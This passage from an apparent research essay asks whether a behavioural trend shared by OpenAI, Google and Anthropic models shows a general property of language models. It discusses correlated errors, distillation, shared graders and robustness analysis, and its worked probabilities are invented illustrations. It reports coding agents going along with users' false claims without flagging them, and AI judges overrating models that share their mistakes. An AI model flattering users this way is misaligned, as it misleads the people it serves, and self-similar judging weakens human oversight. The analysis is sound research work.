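Parikh also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer published a copy after each training stage. Surprisal fell from 5.88 bits after pre-training to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Two later stages lowered it only to 2.15. Some of the first drop reflects the model learning to answer questions. The pre-trained model already ranked the most popular answer first among common answers in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not change that share. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model give answers it already favoured, rather than teaching it new preferences.

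The evidence is weaker for the other behaviours. In the GPT-5 experiment, a default changed while the underlying ability remained, which fits a change in post-training. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI trained the model too strongly to be helpful. Affonso suggests that Claude models are cooperative because Anthropic trains them with a written set of principles (constitutional AI), but acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause. Pre-training data could also differ between developers. The same uncertainty applies to how models respond to pressure and to the moral role-play study, in which family accounted for nearly all the variation in robustness.

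The software around a model can also create an apparent difference between developers. *Low-Cost Assays* describes a test in which users told coding agents something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code went along without mentioning the contradiction in none of its six replies, and OpenAI's Codex did so in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so three times in Google's own software and six times in OpenCode, an independent program. The comparison is small, but the model was the same in both programs, so post-training can't explain the difference between Gemini's two results. Parikh avoided this problem in *Conduct Under Pressure* by giving every model the same instructions without any product software. That makes post-training a more plausible explanation for the differences in manner, but it does not rule out pre-training.

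## Whether agreement among three labs shows a general property of language models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all seem to give in less to pushy users as they become more capable. Anyone who takes such a result as evidence about language models in general is making an argument of this form:

1. The trend appears in all three families.
2. The families differ in the ways that could matter to the trend.
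3. So the trend does not depend on who developed the model.

The claim that a trend appears in all three families is often less well supported than it looks. In Parikh's first pressure tests, for example, the decline among Google's models could have been due to chance. The claim is false for cooperation in economic games, because the small OpenAI and Google models moved in opposite directions.

The claim that the families differ is harder to check, because competing companies can still train on much of the same text, adopt the same published methods and aim at the same benchmarks. Even if both premises hold, they show only that the trend does not depend on which of these three companies built the model. The trend could still be absent from most other language models.

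### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. A result becomes more credible when several different models or methods produce it. The biologist Richard Levins defended this reasoning in 1966 for mathematical models of populations, all of which rest on false simplifications. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes his summary: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one of them.

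Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object to robustness analysis, which treats agreement among models as support for a result. They argue that wrong models can agree because they share a mistake, and that comparing models with one another adds no new observation of the world. According to Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, they regard the method as a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg replies that it can show that if a system has a certain structure, it will behave in a certain way, though whether a real system has that structure is a separate question.

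The complaint about missing observations applies to population models because running one produces no observations of the animals it represents. It doesn't apply to language models, since they are the thing being studied and every test of one produces data. The complaint about shared mistakes does apply to language models, because shared training can lead them to make the same mistakes, as shared assumptions can in population models.

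Climate science has the same problem. *Climate Model Genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the newest international collection at the time were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some groups had exchanged ideas and code with others. Two groups' models could therefore agree because they had inherited the same component. *When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time was not enough to make a forecast likely to be true, to justify significantly more confidence in it, or to make the evidence for it more secure. The forecasts could still be right, but agreement by itself added little support for them. Dethier describes Parker's conclusion as the apparent consensus about climate forecasts, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative than checking whether they agree.

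*Independent* has a fairly precise meaning in this debate, which is that once we know whether a trend is general, finding it in GPT models does not make it any more likely that Gemini models show it too. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses the equivalent condition for mathematical models. It concedes that the agreeing models it considers violate the condition, but maintains that showing their agreement still has value. For language models, the practical question is how badly the three families violate this condition.

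### How similar different developers' models are

Most of the evidence is about how similar models' answers are, which is related to whether their trends are independent but doesn't measure it directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

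Their two largest data sets contained models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. The other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which includes proprietary models. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

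Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which pairs agree most. The predictions below are calculated from their coefficients for Helm.

| Pair of models | Predicted agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different companies | 74% |

On Helm, sharing a developer mattered much less than being accurate. In the Hugging Face data, however, sharing a developer added 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 8, while high accuracy in both models added 5. In both data sets, accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the regression accounted for a shared developer.

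Models from different developers may not provide independent evidence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the models. A study that used them to represent two families would come close to counting one model twice.

The third data set is closer to the open-ended judgements in behavioural tests. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65. For two such models from the same company, it was only 0.02 higher, and this increase was not significant.

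Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined the link with accuracy using a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracy would show. A score of zero therefore means that the models agree no more than they would by chance, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same answers count as similar even if their final choices differ.

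Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It rose more steeply among models that had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 7B, from an institute in Abu Dhabi, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the versions without instruction tuning and 0.17 for those with it. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. The 130 models include Google's open Gemma models but no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the results are only indirect evidence about the three labs' main products.

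Models from different labs can become more similar without their trends agreeing. If one lab's models go from showing a behaviour in 10% of conversations to 30%, and another's go from 50% to 30%, the labs have converged even though the behaviour rose at one and fell at the other. Patel, Crossman and colleagues found convergence in creative answers across 12 developers, which is also compatible with different trends at different labs. Similarity becomes a problem for the cross-family check when something pushes all the families in the same direction.

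### Distillation between developers

Distillation from one company's models to another's could directly produce agreement between them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of distillation in 18 models from eight providers. The models acted as customer-service agents on 150 tasks involving flights, shopping and telecoms. The study compared optional choices, such as whether an agent looks up a reservation before cancelling it. Agreement on required actions would not be evidence of distillation, since any agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool. The study's similarity score combined these optional choices with the agents' habits in ordering actions and reusing earlier results.

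| Model | Similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2 with reasoning (Moonshot) | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.5% |

Kimi-K2 is almost as similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 is. The OpenAI and Google models are less similar to it. GPT-5 resembles Claude less than GPT-4.1 does, while Gemini 3 Pro resembles it more than Gemini 2.5 Pro does. These figures give little reason to think that imitation of Claude produced shared trends at OpenAI and Google, at least in how their 2025 models used tools.

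Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's task records to check that the score responds to distillation. Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A simpler measure of overlap between the sequences of tool calls rose by about 0.2 for both models, so it could not have shown which model Qwen was trained on.

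A high score does not prove that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's outputs, since similar data from elsewhere might have the same effect. The resemblance also depends on the tasks compared. On tasks where both models in a pair succeeded, Kimi-K2's agreement about optional tools was much higher with Claude than with GPT-5 (0.66 against 0.14), but where both failed, it was slightly higher with GPT-5 (0.39 against 0.36). Even so, a researcher who wants a fourth family to test a trend seen in GPT, Gemini and Claude models should probably not choose Kimi-K2 first.

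### Shared properties and shared instruments

Overlapping training data and distillation change the models, so a trend they cause is at least a real trend in the models. A shared benchmark, grader or capability index can make results agree across labs even if the models don't have the trend.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model grades others using its own answers as the answer key. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

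A grader's mistakes can distort a trend in every model family at once. Suppose a grader answers 80% of questions correctly, each stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does, and when a model and the grader both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| True accuracy of the model | Correct answers the grader accepts | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Score |
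|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% | 92% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

True accuracy rises steadily by 20 points, but the score rises and then falls. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models each covered this range, they would all show the same reversal. It would come entirely from the grader, and a correct answer key would remove it.

AI judges can also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues found this pattern across nine judges and 39 models, even after accounting for accuracy (the remaining correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Because capable models make more similar mistakes, a highly capable judge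 may overrate the newest models from every lab and exaggerate an improvement in all three families.

Using judges from several developers only partly helps, because their errors are also correlated. The transcripts Parikh labelled by hand are therefore a more independent check on his pressure tests than agreement among the AI coders.

Agreement between models might also depend on the software used to test them. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points between packages on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages score different things under the same benchmark name. For instance, one compares the probabilities of full answers, while another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Two model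 families might therefore agree when tested with one package but not with another.

Critics of the Epoch Capabilities Index raise a similar problem about the horizontal axis. The index fits the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, to every benchmark, but benchmark designers choose questions that separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks distinguish between models over a narrower or wider range of ability, and the assumed curve is wrong, steady progress could look like acceleration or the reverse. Critics therefore suggest that the 2024 speed-up in both the index and METR's time horizons may reflect a shared measurement artefact, in which case the two measures do not corroborate each other.

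An artefact of this kind makes some forms of agreement less reliable than others. If the index puts models in the right order but distorts the distances between them, a behaviour that rises steadily with true capability will still rise with the index in every family. The shape of the trend is less reliable, because a distortion near an ECI of 150 would bend the trend there in all three families. The index is less likely to explain differences between families that cover the same range, because it distorts them all in the same way.

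### How many families three families are worth

A standard formula translates correlation into an effective number of independent families. If n families' slopes all have variance σ² around the general trend, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of independent slopes would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the effective number is

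n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With three model families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 families. The correlation is between the families' departures from the general trend across language models. It is positive if Google's and Anthropic's slopes tend to be steeper than the general one when OpenAI's is.

| Correlation | Effective number with 3 families | Effective number with 10 families |
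|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding more families with the same correlation helps very little once that correlation is substantial. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number stays below 2 however many families a study includes. A fourth such family would raise it from 1.5 to 1.6. An independent fourth family would raise it to 2.5 if the average were weighted optimally.

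Correlation also makes the slopes look too consistent. When three families depart from the general trend together, they stay close to one another, so the coefficient of variation is low. If the correlation for labs A, B and C is 0.5, the spread among them reflects only half of the variance around the general trend. The correct standard error is then twice the one used earlier, and the 95% interval for the mean slope widens from 3.5–8.5 to 1.0–11.0.

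The three slopes don't show which interval is right. Estimating the correlation between trends would require measuring many different trends in the same families and across more developers. The correlation of 0.65 in the résumé ratings would give an effective number of 1.3, but it is a correlation between errors on individual items, and the correlation between trends could be higher or lower.

### How much agreement should change a belief

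Suppose that if a trend were general, there would be a 0.9 probability that models from all three labs would move in a direction predicted in advance. If it were not general, the probability would be 0.125, as in the earlier coin-flip calculation. Agreement among the three labs would then favour generality by 0.9 / 0.125 = 7.2 to 1, enough to raise a prior belief of 50% to 88%.

Now suppose there is a 0.6 chance that something other than a general property, such as the same grader or the same purchased training data, would make all three labs agree. The probability of agreement without a general trend becomes

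0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65

The evidence now favours generality by only 0.9 / 0.65, or about 1.4 to 1, and the belief should move from 50% to 58%.

| Chance of a shared cause | Probability of agreement if the trend is not general | Evidence for generality | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
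| 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

These probabilities are invented, and reasonable people will choose different ones. But even a 10% chance of a shared cause cuts the original ratio by about two-fifths. If nobody predicted the direction of the trend, the ratio is only 3.6 to 1 before allowing for shared causes.

Finding the trend at a fourth lab exposed to the same shared cause would leave the ratio at 1.4. Finding it at a lab the cause could not have affected would raise the ratio to about 2.7, assuming such a lab would show the trend with probability 0.97 if it were general and 0.5 if it were not. That result would be stronger evidence than the agreement of the first three labs.

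### What agreement can support

Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from the same three slopes. The claims below run roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Support from agreement among the three labs | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The trend is not one vendor's quirk | Strong, if the trend is clear in each family | A check that the instrument did not create it |
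| It holds for these three labs' current assistants | Fairly strong | Tests on several tiers and with other prompts and graders |
| It holds for language models generally | Weak | Families with different data and training methods |
| Capability causes it | Weak | Experiments that vary capability and little else |
| It will hold for future models | Weak | Successful predictions of new releases |

*SafetyRepro* makes only the first of these claims. Li and colleagues tested how much scores on five benchmarks change with the prompt and the scoring method, and whether larger models are less sensitive to these choices. For this part of the study, they used two sizes of Qwen-2.5 and two of Yi-1.5, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

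| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5, 7B to 32B | Yi-1.5, 9B to 34B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 21.7 to 3.7 | 10.2 to 4.2 |
| XSTest (unnecessary refusals) | 34.6 to 6.8 | 13.9 to 2.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 1.4 to 0 | 2.0 to 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 to 63.1 | 21.7 to 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 to 46.2 | 41.1 to 44.2 |

In both families, the gap shrinks on the same three benchmarks and grows on the same two. Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern is not unique to Qwen, but they explicitly decline to claim a scaling law or extend the result to closed models. Results from two families with two sizes each can support little more than that conclusion. CrowS-Pairs adds little support even for this, because its scores hardly varied in the smaller models.

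A trend that holds within several model families may not hold for language models in general. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a reply, such as its length or which animal a story would feature, from a model's internal activity before it had written a word. Within the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 families, predictions were better for larger models, which Dong and colleagues interpret as better planning. But size was not a reliable guide to planning when they compared models from different families.

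Larger models therefore planned better than smaller ones within each family, but a 70-billion-parameter model did not necessarily plan better than a 30-billion-parameter model from another family. Dong and colleagues suggest that architecture and other factors matter as well as size. The four families they count come from only two developers, Meta and Alibaba, so the agreement among them is less broad than it sounds.

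The evidence on giving in to pressure supports claims further down the list than the evidence on any other behaviour in the previous section. Meta's models showed no trend in the first scenes, which is a slight reason not to extend the claim to all language models. The evidence that capability is the cause is weaker still, because Parikh's data can't separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

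### When the shared cause is the general property

A defender of the cross-family check can reply that some shared causes are part of what makes a trend general. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If that text makes more capable models less likely to accept false arithmetic, the trend is a property of language models as developers build them, even though the families share its cause. Families with nothing in common would hardly be language models.

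Whether agreement among three labs shows a general property of language models depends on how many models share its cause. Nearly all language models are trained on human text, so a trend caused by that training should also appear at other labs. Training on human ratings is common to most commercial assistants but not to the pre-trained models underneath them, so a trend it causes supports a claim only about assistants. Data that the three labs bought from the same contractor might affect only their models. Agreement produced by a shared grader is not evidence of a property of the models.

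Weisberg's conditional form suits such cases. For example, the claim "Models that developers train on human text and then on human ratings become firmer as they become more capable" specifies which models it covers and what would count against it. One reason to mention the later training explicitly is that Goel and colleagues found evidence that similarity grows faster in instruction-tuned models. Another is that most of the move towards conventional answers in Parikh's test of OLMo came with supervised fine-tuning.

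A company choosing among current GPT, Gemini and Claude models needs to know only that all three show the trend. Forecasting what will happen when a lab changes its training methods also requires knowing why they show it.

### Tests that separate the explanations

More models from the same three labs would leave every shared cause in place. Three other kinds of test add more.

The best model family to add is one that the suspected cause of the agreement could not have affected. If that cause is distillation from Claude, a suitable choice is a model whose developer documents its training data, or one with low similarity to Claude on a measure like that of Yang and colleagues. If the suspected cause is the grader, adding a family does not help, and the study needs human labels or an answer key instead. Dissimilar families are often less capable, so a study has to check that they reach the capability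 range where the trend appears.

In controlled training, a research group can train models of different sizes on the same data and with the same later training, so that capability changes but the developer's other choices do not. It can then repeat the series without the suspected shared cause, for example by removing text that other AI models wrote. If the trend remains, that cause was not necessary for it. Yang and colleagues changed a model's habits with 200 task records, which suggests that some of this work needs little data. But results from small experimental models may not hold for frontier models, and removing data may also lower capability. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

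A researcher can publish the fitted trend, with a range for the expected result, before a new model comes out. This prevents the researcher from making choices after seeing the data, and it directly tests whether the trend holds for future models. Parikh's preregistered replication instead tested mostly the same kinds of models on new scenes.

One new release may be only weak evidence of whether a trend continues. Lab A's line predicts a rate of 50% for a model at a capability of 5, one unit beyond the lab's latest model, with a 95% prediction interval of about 40% to 60%. If the rate had stopped rising at 44%, the line's value for the latest model, the new result would probably still fall inside that interval. At a capability of 7, the line predicts 62%, with an interval of 48% to 76%, so a result of 44% would count against the trend. Even a correct prediction would not show whether capability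 or a shared cause was responsible, because the next models from the same labs will probably share much of the same training.
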